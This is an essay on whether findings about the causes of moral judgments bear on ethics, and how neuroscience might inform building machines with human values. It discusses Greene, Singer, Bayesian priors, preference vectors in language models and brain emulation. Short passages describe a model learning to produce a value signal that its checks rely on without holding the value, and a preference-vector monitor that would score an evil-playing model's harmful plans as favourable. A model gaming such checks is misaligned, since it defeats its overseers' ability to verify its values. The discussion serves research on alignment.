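A predictor that matched people's verdicts in every case would also match their prejudices. To filter out the prejudices, an engineer might look at where each verdict comes from and give less weight to verdicts that come from, for example, disgust or an instinct that suited life in small bands. Some philosophers and psychologists have argued about ethics in this way. They have to show how a fact about what caused a judgment bears on whether anyone should believe it.

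### The missing premise

Suppose the trustee in Bern thinks it would be wrong to keep all the money, and researchers trace her judgment to years of disappointed looks from her father. That alone doesn't imply anything about whether keeping the money is wrong, because her father may have taught her well or badly. To draw a conclusion about that, we also need a premise about what the process that produced her judgment responds to and whether it ought to respond to that.

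*Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?* (Lott, 2016) discusses a simple example from Greene. Juries in death penalty cases are sensitive to race, and they ought not to be, so they make bad decisions at least some of the time. The first premise is a scientific finding, but the second is a moral assumption that no amount of data about juries would establish.

The extra premise can also concern reliability. Suppose a woman condemns 60% of the acts that are wrong and 60% of those that are not. Her condemnation is no evidence that an act is wrong, just as activity in a brain region that is equally active in every kind of task is no evidence of which task a person is doing. Learning this about her would "debunk" her judgments in the sense that they would no longer count as evidence, but it would not show that the acts she condemns are permissible. According to *The Neuroscience of Moral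 Judgment*, many philosophers who study moral knowledge think that a justified judgment must be a response to morally relevant reasons as well as reliable.

A difficulty either way is that a researcher has to know something about which acts are wrong before filling in the percentages or saying which reasons are relevant.

### Two ways to kill a stranger

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, used Greene's early imaging results to argue that people should stop trusting their different reactions to the two trolley cases. His argument has roughly this form:

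1. People condemn pushing the stranger but accept hitting the switch because only the thought of pushing provokes a strong, automatic emotional response.
2. Humans evolved this response in small groups, where all violence was at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling. Nothing in their past resembled a railway switch.
3. It makes no moral difference whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible two hundred years ago.
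4. So the difference between the two reactions reflects something morally irrelevant, and nobody should expect to find a principle that justifies it.

The third premise connects the science to a moral conclusion. Singer says explicitly that the science alone does not prove any moral view right or wrong, and he rejects the idea that whatever evolution favours is good.

Singer also applies his argument beyond trolley cases. Critics of utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare overall, often rely on cases in which it seems to have shocking implications. In one, a sheriff could frame an innocent man to stop a mob from lynching half a dozen others. The critics argue that if utilitarianism requires the sheriff to frame him, it must be false, because we know that doing so would be wrong. Singer replies that this "knowledge" may just be another inherited reaction.

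Singer thinks the same cannot be said of the thought that five deaths are worse than one. Evolution gave people a strong love for their children and a weaker love for their cousins, but little concern for strangers as such, so it is unlikely to have produced the idea that everyone's good counts equally. He compares that idea to the axioms that the philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought reason could grasp directly. Singer also took the slow answers of people who approved of pushing as a sign that they had reasoned past an emotion, but those response times turned out to be an artefact.

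In a 2008 essay, "The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul", Greene extended the argument to characteristically deontological judgments in general. He claimed that these judgments are unlikely to track the moral truth because morally irrelevant factors influence them. He added that philosophers who defend duties and rights are mostly building justifications for judgments they have already reached through emotion.

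### Taking the brain out of the argument

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, first rejects three arguments that are easy to confuse with this one. The crudest is that deontological judgments are worthless because they come from emotion. But many philosophers have thought that emotions help people notice what matters, and anyone who makes this argument needs a reason to think they are wrong. The second argument treats emotional responses as heuristics, quick rules of thumb that often give wrong answers. Psychologists can show that a heuristic fails on probability problems because they know the right answers, but people disagree about the right answers in ethics. The third argument is that evolution produced these judgments for conditions that no longer exist. Berker finds it hard to believe that evolution didn't help produce utilitarian judgments too. It presumably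 also helped produce people's ability to do mathematics and science, which anyone who cites brain scans has to trust.

The premise about irrelevant features is better, but Berker thinks it makes the neuroscience redundant. Whether it matters that a killing is at close quarters is a moral question, which a person can answer by reflection alone. If it doesn't matter, then judgments that depend on it are suspect, whatever part of the brain produces them. The argument would be just as strong if it left out the word "emotional", or if a single system produced both kinds of judgment.

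It is also hard to tell which features of a case people respond to. In a case invented by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. A bystander can save them by pushing the tray round, but it will crush someone standing beside it. This is violence at close quarters, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. By 2014, Greene had concluded that two features explain most of the difference between people's responses to the switch and footbridge cases: whether the killer uses the force of her own muscles, and whether she harms the victim as a means of saving the others or as a side effect. Hardly anyone would defend the first as morally important, but many ethicists have long thought that the second is, so responding to it is not obviously a mistake.

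Opponents of utilitarianism can also use this argument against it, by saying that adding up lives ignores something relevant, such as the fact that a benefit to five people does nothing to compensate the one who dies. The two sides are then back to comparing moral intuitions.

Berker allows that neuroscience can supply clues. If a brain region that usually distinguishes intended from unintended acts is active when people consider certain dilemmas, researchers might check whether their verdicts depend on intention. He compares this to a friend who suggests trying a theorem in a proof. The suggestion may be invaluable, but the finished proof doesn't depend on it.

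### Greene's answer

In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, first published in 2014, Greene replied that cognitive science can inform ethics by two routes. Lott describes both routes and rejects them.

The direct route starts with the case of Joe and Jane, siblings who are separated in childhood, meet again as adults, fall in love, and take precautions against having children. Many people feel inclined to condemn them. Greene assumes, as a scientific premise, that this inclination comes from an emotional response that evolved to prevent birth defects. If birth defects are not an issue here and we have no other reason to condemn the couple, we ought not to condemn them.

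The argument seems to depend entirely on the clause about having no other reason. Greene says the clause only keeps people from avoiding the conflict between their emotion and its explanation. Lott is not persuaded, and argues that whether people should condemn all incest depends on whether there is a good reason to, not on where the feeling comes from.

Lott's dilemma overlooks people who treat the feeling itself as evidence. In a study that Singer describes, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told participants about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most participants said this was wrong. They suggested reasons that the story had already ruled out, and many ended up saying that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Someone who says this is treating her reaction as a sign that some reason exists, as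 a doctor might trust her unease about a patient before she can say what is wrong. If the participant would react the same way whether or not there was such a reason, she has lost her only evidence. So explaining where a judgment comes from can matter, but only to people who have nothing else to support it.

The indirect route is more ambitious:

1. As the dual-process theory holds, deontological judgments depend mainly on automatic emotional responses and utilitarian ones on conscious reasoning.
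2. Automatic responses work well only where trial and error has shaped them, whether through genes, culture or a person's own experience.
3. So when people face problems of which they have too little experience, they should rely less on automatic responses and more on conscious reasoning. To do otherwise would be to count on a "cognitive miracle".
4. A problem is probably unfamiliar in this sense if it comes from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about what to do without disagreeing about the facts.
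5. The trolley cases are unfamiliar by at least one of these tests.
6. So people should give less weight to their deontological judgments about such cases.

This version avoids Berker's main objection. The second premise concerns how learning works, and someone can accept it without deciding whether muscular force or using a person as a means is morally important. The first premise is also necessary, because the conclusion depends on which process produces which judgment. Behavioural experiments could support the first premise as well as brain scans, so the argument depends more on psychology than on neuroscience.

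The argument has other weaknesses. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises the notion of unfamiliarity. People have plenty of experience of pushing and being pushed, but not of situations in which a push saves five lives. One could describe almost any hard case as familiar or unfamiliar by choosing which features to mention. A reason to distrust one process also does not show that the other works better. Conscious reasoning has had no practice on these problems either, and it needs a starting point. Greene himself told Harvard Magazine that "reason by itself doesn't have any ends, or goals".

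The phrase "work well" is also a problem, because trial and error improves a response only by some standard of success. For genes, the standard is the number of surviving descendants, and for a child it may be whether her parents approve. Neither standard is moral correctness, so even the most familiar judgments could be mistaken.

### If one value falls, why not all of them?

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), the philosopher Guy Kahane argued that this kind of doubt is hard to limit to only some value judgments. The debunking arguments he examines combine a causal premise (some process explains why people hold a belief) with an epistemic one (the process does not track the truth of such beliefs). If natural selection is such a process, the argument applies to a parent's belief that she should favour her own child, but also to the belief that pain is bad, since animals that did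 not mind injury would have left fewer descendants. Singer needs the belief about pain because, even if reason alone can show that we should count everyone's good equally, we cannot apply that principle without some idea of what is good for people.

Berker discusses two philosophers who had already taken the argument further. Richard Joyce concluded that all moral judgments are unjustified, and Sharon Street concluded that all value judgments would be unjustified if certain kinds of moral realism were true. Moral realism here is the view that some things are good or right whatever anyone's attitudes are. Joyce and Street can exempt arithmetic from the argument because arithmetical beliefs help people survive by being true. If someone sees three wolves enter a wood and two come out, the belief that one is still there helps her because it is true. But the belief that she should feed her children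 helps her genes spread whether or not it is true.

Realists have tried to explain why evolved judgments might still be roughly right. David Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection gave people beliefs that favour survival, so those beliefs would tend to agree with the moral truth even though neither influenced the other. Critics object that "survival is good" is one of the beliefs in question. Enoch can answer that nobody can defend the reliability of the senses without relying on them at some point. This answer is reasonable, but someone who started from "my own group matters most" could defend her judgments the same way.

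In a narrower argument from 2012, Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek claimed that evolutionary explanations don't undermine the principle of equal concern. They reasoned that following it would not have helped people pass on their genes, and might have hindered them, so people probably accept it because of reasoning. This assumes that evolution doesn't explain their acceptance indirectly. But it might, for example if people who could argue impartially in front of others won more allies.

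Street prefers to give up realism. On her view, what is valuable for a person depends on that person's own attitudes, once they are consistent and informed. Evolution shaped our values by shaping these attitudes, and there is no independent truth from which it could have led us away. Kahane points out that this would also undermine Singer's argument, which requires a truth that the footbridge reaction fails to track. A drawback of Street's view is that a person whose attitudes coherently favour cruelty would be making no mistake about what she has reason to do.

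### Feelings that learn

All these arguments treat emotional responses as fairly crude. The philosopher Peter Railton has used research on learning to argue the opposite. Bioethics Today's *In Defense of Intuition* reports a talk in which he tried to counter the widespread distrust of intuitive responses. In a 2014 paper, he argued that the affective system, which produces feelings about people and situations, constantly updates its expectations based on experience. A feeling can therefore combine more information than a person could put into words.

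The child in the earlier example learned to dislike pushing from seeing other children cry. Her aversion is automatic, but it exists because pushing hurts people, which is a good reason not to push. By the standard that many moral epistemologists accept, her judgment may be justified even though she never thinks about that reason.

This also suggests a better defence of the people who condemned the brother and sister. They could not name any harm because the story said there was none. But they may have learned from experience that people who take such risks with a close relationship usually get hurt, and a choice can be reckless even if it turns out well.

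People's aversion to pushing a stranger off the footbridge may also be informative, because someone who can do it is probably not trustworthy in other situations. Singer partly concedes this when he says that we might withhold praise from people capable of it, for fear that they will push others when it saves nobody. But he thinks this concerns how to treat the person and does not make the act wrong. A defender of intuition would have to show that the aversion responds to the act's wrongness as well as to the character of someone who could do it.

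In his reply to Railton, Greene (2017) grants that moral intuitions guide everyday cooperation within a group reasonably well, where people learn quickly what happens when they cheat their friends. He has doubts about relying on them in conflicts between groups. Learning is only as good as the examples and feedback it is based on, so someone whose neighbours always praised her for putting outsiders last may come to feel, strongly and sincerely, that outsiders matter less.

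Railton and Greene disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If feelings are products of learning, saying that a feeling is only an emotion, or that it comes from experience, doesn't settle whether to trust it. An investigator would have to find out what the person learned from and decide whether those lessons were good.

### Favouritism and fairness in the same scanner

Suppose an engineer builds a machine to distribute 16 generators after a storm. The machine's owners live in a village of 100 people, and 300 people in the next village need power just as badly. She scans the owners' brains while they consider different ways to divide the generators, and finds two signals. One rises with the number of generators their own village gets, and the other rises as the number of generators per person becomes more equal between the villages. A machine that maximised the first signal would give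 all 16 generators to the owners' village, while one that maximised the second would give 4 to the owners' village and 12 to the next.

If both signals replicate and predict the owners' choices, and stimulating either region shifts those choices, the engineer knows that favouritism and fairness both influence her customers. She cannot determine from the data which to copy. If she weights the signals equally, the villages get 10 and 6, and she has made a moral decision about how much favouritism is acceptable. A larger signal would not justify a larger weight, because a strong motive can be a bad one.

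The history of the two motives doesn't help us choose between them. On Singer's account, people favour relatives because genes that lead them to do so spread. A sense of fairness grew out of exchanges like those of monkeys that pick parasites off each other and turn on any partner that doesn't return the favour. Both motives are ancient and emotional, and people have daily experience of both, so none of the tests of origin separates them. Calling the preference for relatives a "bias" already assumes that it is mistaken, yet most people think something is wrong with a father who treats his daughter exactly like a stranger's child.

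This matters for Sarma and Hay's proposal to start a machine off with mammalian values, which include rage as well as care for one's own young. The machine would then learn from people, who would give it many examples of favouritism. Sarma and Hay expect a hybrid of neuroscience and ethics, and do not claim that neuroscience replaces ethics. They say their approach could also be combined with a fixed set of ethical rules and no value learning. They also note that norms may lose their purpose when circumstances change, as when a family escapes from a war zone to a peaceful country. That might be a reason to discount favouritism that arose from scarcity, but someone would still have to decide what the norm's purpose was.

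### Choosing after reflection

One proposal is to work back and forth between particular judgments and general principles, revising whichever seems less secure until they fit. The philosopher John Rawls called the result "reflective equilibrium". The owners might first think they should keep every generator, then notice that they would object if the next village did the same, and give up either the judgment or the objection.

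Singer thinks Rawls was wrong to treat moral judgments like a scientist's data. A scientific theory has to explain the observations, but a moral theory is about what people should do, and the right one might contradict most of what they now believe. People may oppose euthanasia, for example, only because they grew up in a society shaped by nearly two thousand years of Christianity. Norman Daniels has defended a wider version of Rawls's method, in which people also consider arguments about where their judgments come from. Singer doesn't object to this version but considers it nearly empty, because it no longer rules out any starting point or conclusion. It still requires consistency, but someone who accepts that every village should look after its own can meet that requirement.

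Another proposal is to keep the judgments that a person would endorse after reflection, once she knows the facts and understands what causes her judgments. Christine Korsgaard has defended a test of this kind for morality as a whole. Science can help people apply the test by identifying those causes. A juror who learns that the defendant's race affected her verdict will probably see this as a reason to change her mind, while a mother who learns that natural selection explains her love for her son probably won't.

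But reflection may only repeat the first reaction. Haidt's participants reflected, ran out of reasons and kept their verdict. The outcome can also depend on which arguments a person hears first, how long she thinks, and whether she is hungry or frightened. Someone has to specify the right conditions for reflection, and that choice is no more neutral than deciding to trust the unhurried choices of the woman in the café. A machine would usually also have to predict what people would conclude, since few have reflected on how to divide generators.

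People may also reach different conclusions. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed that a powerful machine should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, as far as their wishes agreed. Some owners might still favour their own village however long they thought, and the more often this happens, the less guidance the proposal gives. If the engineer instead let everyone affected vote, and all 400 people voted for their own side, the larger village would get all 16 generators and the machine would have copied the majority's favouritism.

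## What must a correlation show before engineers can build on it?

Once an engineer has decided which human motives a machine should share, she has to judge whether the research on those motives is good enough for her purpose. She could use a correlation as a starting assumption for a machine that goes on to learn from people, as extra evidence about what one person values, as a design to copy, or as a check on a finished system. A starting assumption needs the least evidence, because later observations can correct it.

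### A head start for a learning machine

Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious but fails to recognise what the pet means to the family. They add that on a farm the same animal may be both a companion and food. Suppose a robot has to find out whether a family keeps its rabbit as a pet or for meat, and everything it observes, such as a child stroking the rabbit, favours the true answer by two to one. By Bayes' rule,

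odds on the truth after *n* observations = starting odds × 2^*n*.

The robot acts once it is 99% confident, which means odds of at least 99 to 1.

| Starting confidence in the truth | Starting odds | Observations needed | Odds by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 4 | 144 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 7 | 128 to 1 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 | 114 to 1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 14 | 165 to 1 |

Compared with even odds, a good starting assumption saves three observations and a very bad one requires seven more. The last row also understates the problem. A robot that gives the truth a 1% chance is already 99% confident in the wrong answer, so under its own rule it would act at once. It would make 14 observations only if someone had told it to wait.

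Real observations can also mislead, since even people who love a rabbit complain about it. If two observations in three favour the truth and the third favours the wrong answer, the robot needs about three times as many observations as it would if they all favoured the truth. It also reaches 99% confidence in the wrong answer about 0.8% of the time if it starts from even odds, 0.1% if it starts 90% confident in the truth, and 6% if it starts 90% confident in the wrong answer.

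The engineer therefore has to know how often her starting assumption is right. If it is right in nine homes out of ten and the robot starts at 90%, the robot learns faster on average and makes the wrong decision in about 0.7% of homes. If the assumption is right in only six homes out of ten but the robot still starts at 90%, it makes the wrong decision in about 2.5% of homes.

None of this requires a mechanism. A survey of what families do with rabbits could supply the starting odds just as well as a theory of mammalian emotion could, and probably more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues also suggest choosing the machine's early experiences carefully, as parents do for their children. This could help more than a better starting assumption. If each observation favoured the truth by eight to one, a robot starting from even odds would need only three observations.

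### Evidence about one person

Brain signals could also add to what a machine learns from one person's words and choices, but the correlation would have to hold for that person, not just on average across a group. Donoso accepts that brain data are noisy and differ between individuals, and relies on methods that align the signals of different people. In their review *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) recommend recording a few people for tens or even hundreds of hours each.

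The signals must also carry information that the person's words and choices don't. Mineault and colleagues compare how much information different sources carry. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, and one estimate puts the limit for a wide range of behaviour at 10 bits per second. Researchers have decoded text from fMRI at about 7 bits per second and spelling from EEG at about 1.3. But these decoders recover what someone is trying to say or spell, which a machine could learn more easily by listening.

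To be worth collecting, brain data would have to help with questions that people can't or won't answer. Mineault and colleagues suggest questions about intent, malice and judgments of trust. They cite one attempt to fine-tune language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions. It produced null results, possibly because there was too little data.

### What each use demands

Researchers can test a correlation in four ways. They can check whether the signal follows value itself or something that usually accompanies it, such as attention. They can test whether the signal predicts the judgments of new people in new situations. They can change the source of the signal and see whether the judgments change. They can also try to describe the finding abstractly enough that it could apply to something other than a brain.

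| Use | What matters most | What the engineer can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | Prediction for new people, with a known error rate | A known cause |
| Evidence about one person | Specificity, and prediction for her in new situations | A description that holds outside the brain |
| Design to copy | Survival under intervention, and a description that holds outside the brain | Accuracy about any one person |
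| Check on a finished system | Specificity, and prediction when the system does something new | A full account of how the system works |

A check becomes less reliable if developers train a machine until it passes. The machine may learn to produce the signal without the value that used to come with it, as a student can learn to pass an exam without understanding the subject.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

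In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a standard, mutual manipulability, for deciding which parts belong to a mechanism. Something is part of the mechanism behind an activity if an experimenter can change the activity by changing the part, and can change the part by changing the activity. The OFC meets both conditions when monkeys choose between juices, because electrical current applied there biases their choices and new offers change how its neurons fire. The vmPFC meets only the second condition for pleasure. Its activity rises when people enjoy something, but damage to it seems to leave most of the enjoyment intact.

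The standard needs some refinement because blood flow would meet it. Stopping the blood supply to the brain would end all choosing, and choosing changes blood flow, yet nobody thinks that blood flow weighs one juice against another. We can exclude it by requiring that a small change in the part favour one juice over the other, as the current did, rather than just switch choice on or off.

The two conditions are also less independent than they look. An experimenter changes the offer, which affects the neurons and, through them, the choice. She can't change the choice first and then measure how the neurons respond, because their activity is part of the choice.

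### The same value in another material

Knowing about a part of the human brain is little use to engineers unless they can describe what it does in terms that also apply to machines. Philosophers call this problem multiple realisation. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that creatures as different as people and octopuses could both be in pain, so pain can't be identical to one kind of brain state. If the same is true of valuing, a machine could value things without anything like a vmPFC. That is encouraging for engineers, but it also means that knowing where value signals occur in people doesn't tell them where to look in a machine.

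William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that arguments like Putnam's rely on loose descriptions of minds but detailed descriptions of brains. Human and octopus pain count as the same state only if we ignore many differences between them, and if we described the two brains just as loosely, their brain states might count as the same too. Neuroscientists already match brain areas across species. The objection supports taking research on rats and monkeys seriously, but it is less useful for computers, which have no matching areas.

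Research on songbirds gives engineers a better model. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises it. According to Mineault and colleagues, the bird's dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected and less when it comes out worse, and these signals reach circuits that learn from reward. An engineer could describe the procedure without mentioning neurons: store an example, compare each attempt with it, and reinforce whatever goes better than expected.

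Mineault and colleagues conjecture that people may acquire abstract values from their mentors in a similar way. Engineers could test the procedure in software before anyone confirms it in people, though it would instill a bad tutor's values just as well.

### Donkey Kong transistors

We can test how far the methods of neuroscience take us by using them on a system that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used them on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original video games. Jonas and Kording treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as behaviours of an animal.

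Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games. These transistors help with simple operations such as addition, which are not specific to any game, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of them were Donkey Kong transistors.

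Craver's standard wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because a part can meet it without our learning what the part does. If Donkey Kong can't run without a transistor, and the transistor switches differently when the game runs, then the transistor meets the standard and is a working part of the mechanism. Researchers could make the same mistake about a brain area if they had tested it only with moral dilemmas and other tasks needed the same operation.

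Methods that only observe the chip were also misleading. Jonas and Kording show five transistors whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as the activity of neurons in a value experiment varies with the size of an offer. None of the five is directly involved in setting the brightness. Average activity over patches of the chip, which they compare to an fMRI signal, had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. They also inferred that one region influenced another when its past activity helped to predict the other's later activity. This method detected some real connections and missed others.

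Brains differ from microprocessors, and whether a game starts is a crude measure of behaviour. Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) attributes the problem to the lack of a theory about which structures do which jobs, not a lack of data. Valuation research is somewhat better off because its theories make testable predictions, such as which juice an animal will be more likely to choose when a current is applied to its OFC.

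### Changing a language model's preferences

Language models are a closer comparison, because they make choices and researchers can read and alter every number inside them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave two models pairs of tasks and let them choose which to complete. They used the choices to estimate a utility for each task. They looked for a weighted sum of each model's internal activity that predicted these utilities, and called the weights a preference vector.

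The weighted sum predicted the utilities of new tasks with correlations of 0.87 for the model Gemma and 0.94 for the model Qwen. Leaving out a whole topic when fitting the weights lowered the correlations only to 0.83 and 0.87. Predictors that used only the tasks' content did worse.

The score also changed when the model's preferences did. In its usual role, Gemma scored harmful tasks 4.5 points below harmless ones. When a prompt told it to play an evil character, it scored them 1.2 points above. The content-based predictor still scored harmful tasks lower.

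Gilg and colleagues then intervened by adding the vector to Gemma's internal activity at the words describing one task and subtracting it at the words describing the other. The chance that Gemma would choose the first task ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on the direction and strength of the intervention. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the range of strengths to display after seeing the results, partly to exclude settings that made the output incoherent, but the effect is too large for that choice to explain.

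The result is less convincing as evidence that the vector is specific to preference. The same score separated true statements from false ones, which Gilg and colleagues count as a sign that the vector generalises. It could also mean that the vector tracks something broader than preference, such as whether a text is appropriate in context. *BACH-V* (2026) tested specificity directly with detectors for different values. Each detector responded more strongly to text about its own value than to text about the others, and weakening the internal representation of a value changed the model's decisions.

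Other experiments suggest that "value" can refer to different things inside a model. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports that pushing a model's activity along one internal direction changes how confident the model says it is and how often it goes back to correct itself. But raising an option's value in the user's text did not make the model choose it more often. Gilg and colleagues did change choices by altering activity along their own direction at the prompt's words, so engineers can't assume the two directions are interchangeable.

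Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated the effect of a model's internal state from the effect of the text. They attached an internal pattern associated with good or bad to one of two meaningless "zones", removed it, and then let the model choose between the zones. In seven models, the pattern shifted later choices even when the visible text was identical. The effect was nearly absent in a base model, which is trained only to predict text, and emerged during further training on which of two answers is better.

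These experiments suggest that an abstract description of a value signal can apply to something other than a brain, because activity in the models predicts choices, changes with preferences, and alters choices when researchers alter it. Some of the resemblance to brains comes from the method, since Gilg and colleagues searched for activity that predicted choices, as neuroeconomists do. The experiments concern what models choose, so they don't show that the models have human values.

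The preference vector would be a poor check on whether a model's values are good. A high score means that the character the model is playing favours a task. When the model played the evil character, increasing activity along the vector made it more evil. Someone who calibrated the score on the helpful assistant and took high scores as a sign of safety could approve a harmful plan.

### Simulating worms, flies and fish

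Sarma and colleagues proposed to study simple animals alongside human values. They want detailed simulations of a worm with 302 neurons, a fruit fly with about 100,000 and a zebrafish with about 10 million, each controlling a simulated body. Researchers could then give these animals the tests that AI safety researchers have devised for artificial agents, such as tests for needless side effects or for shortcuts to reward. They could also compare how prone different species are to addiction, and try adding components that reduce it.

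The work has advanced furthest in small animals. Mineault and colleagues report that researchers have mapped all the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly. A simulation built on this map, with very simple model neurons, reproduces the fly's feeding and grooming. The worm has been harder to model than its size suggests. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, but some of its neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside these connections, so signals don't always spread as one would predict from the wiring.

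The main objection is that feeding and grooming are very far from value judgments. Sarma and colleagues point out that insects share many of the chemical systems behind motivation with vertebrates, and that zebrafish have basal ganglia, deep brain structures that also help control movement in people. These similarities make the simulations relevant to simple drives, but much less relevant to judgments about promises or fairness. Even a perfect simulation might not explain those drives, just as the simulated chip ran Donkey Kong perfectly without explaining how.

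### Inferring the brain's goals

Mineault and colleagues assess eight ways in which neuroscience might help make AI safe. The one closest to human values is to infer the brain's loss and reward functions, the quantities a learning system tries to reduce or increase, and give selected ones to machines.

Mineault and colleagues point out that many human rewards shrink as a person gets more of them. The first glass of water is worth far more to a thirsty person than the fifth. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine turns the world into paper clips. A machine whose rewards shrank in this way would probably stop making paper clips long before that point. But some human rewards shrink much less. Food never entirely loses its appeal, and the paper cites speculation that the brain treats money in the same way. An engineer who copied that kind of reward could build a machine that never stops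 seeking more of it.

The main objection is that current data don't identify the brain's goals. Researchers often train artificial networks on different goals and see which network's internal activity best matches brain recordings. On nine vision datasets, the best matches have barely improved in six years. In one language study, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain responses of people who spoke only English. Those people were not translating German, so a good match doesn't show that the brain shares the network's goal.

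Mineault and colleagues recommend combining experiments designed to distinguish between goals with interventions on the brain. They also describe a proposal to copy the brain's history instead, by training machines on tasks in roughly the order animals evolved to perform them, from movement to cooperation. Recognising intermediate stages can shorten a search. Someone who has to get 20 yes-or-no choices right faces about a million combinations, but if she can recognise four correct stages along the way, she needs to try at most 80. The saving depends on choosing the right stages, as with the robot's starting assumption, and nobody knows which stages of evolution matter for values that suit a machine.

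### Copying a brain without understanding it

Emulation would avoid the need to identify goals. Researchers would map a person's brain and simulate its neurons on a computer, hoping to reproduce the person's values as well. If the copy were accurate enough, they wouldn't have to know which neural activity corresponds to a value judgment, so the correlations wouldn't matter.

The obstacles are mostly practical and very large. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. When Mineault and colleagues wrote, researchers had mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. Scanning a whole brain within ten years would take about 50,000 of the fastest electron microscopes, and the total cost would be $20 trillion to $59 trillion, mostly to pay people to correct the map by hand. A newer method would label each neuron with its own molecular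 barcode so a computer could trace it more easily. Mineault and colleagues think this could cut the cost to under $1 billion within ten years, but nobody has shown that the method works at that scale.

A map of the brain's connections is also not enough, because it usually doesn't show how strong each connection is or how learning changes it. Researchers have simulated networks as large as the human brain using very simple model neurons, but nobody knows whether such simulations would preserve a person's values. More realistic neurons require far more computation. Simulating one second of activity in a network of 30,000 to 50,000 of them takes about 500 hours on a single processor core. If computing time rises in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of a human brain's activity would take about a billion hours on that core.

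The main objection to emulation is that researchers who copy without understanding can't tell which errors matter. A copy could speak and remember like the original but care slightly less about strangers, and finding the fault would require the knowledge that emulation was meant to make unnecessary. Even a perfect copy might not keep its values. Mineault and colleagues point out that identical twins can lead very different lives, so a copy of an honest person could change once its experiences differed from hers.
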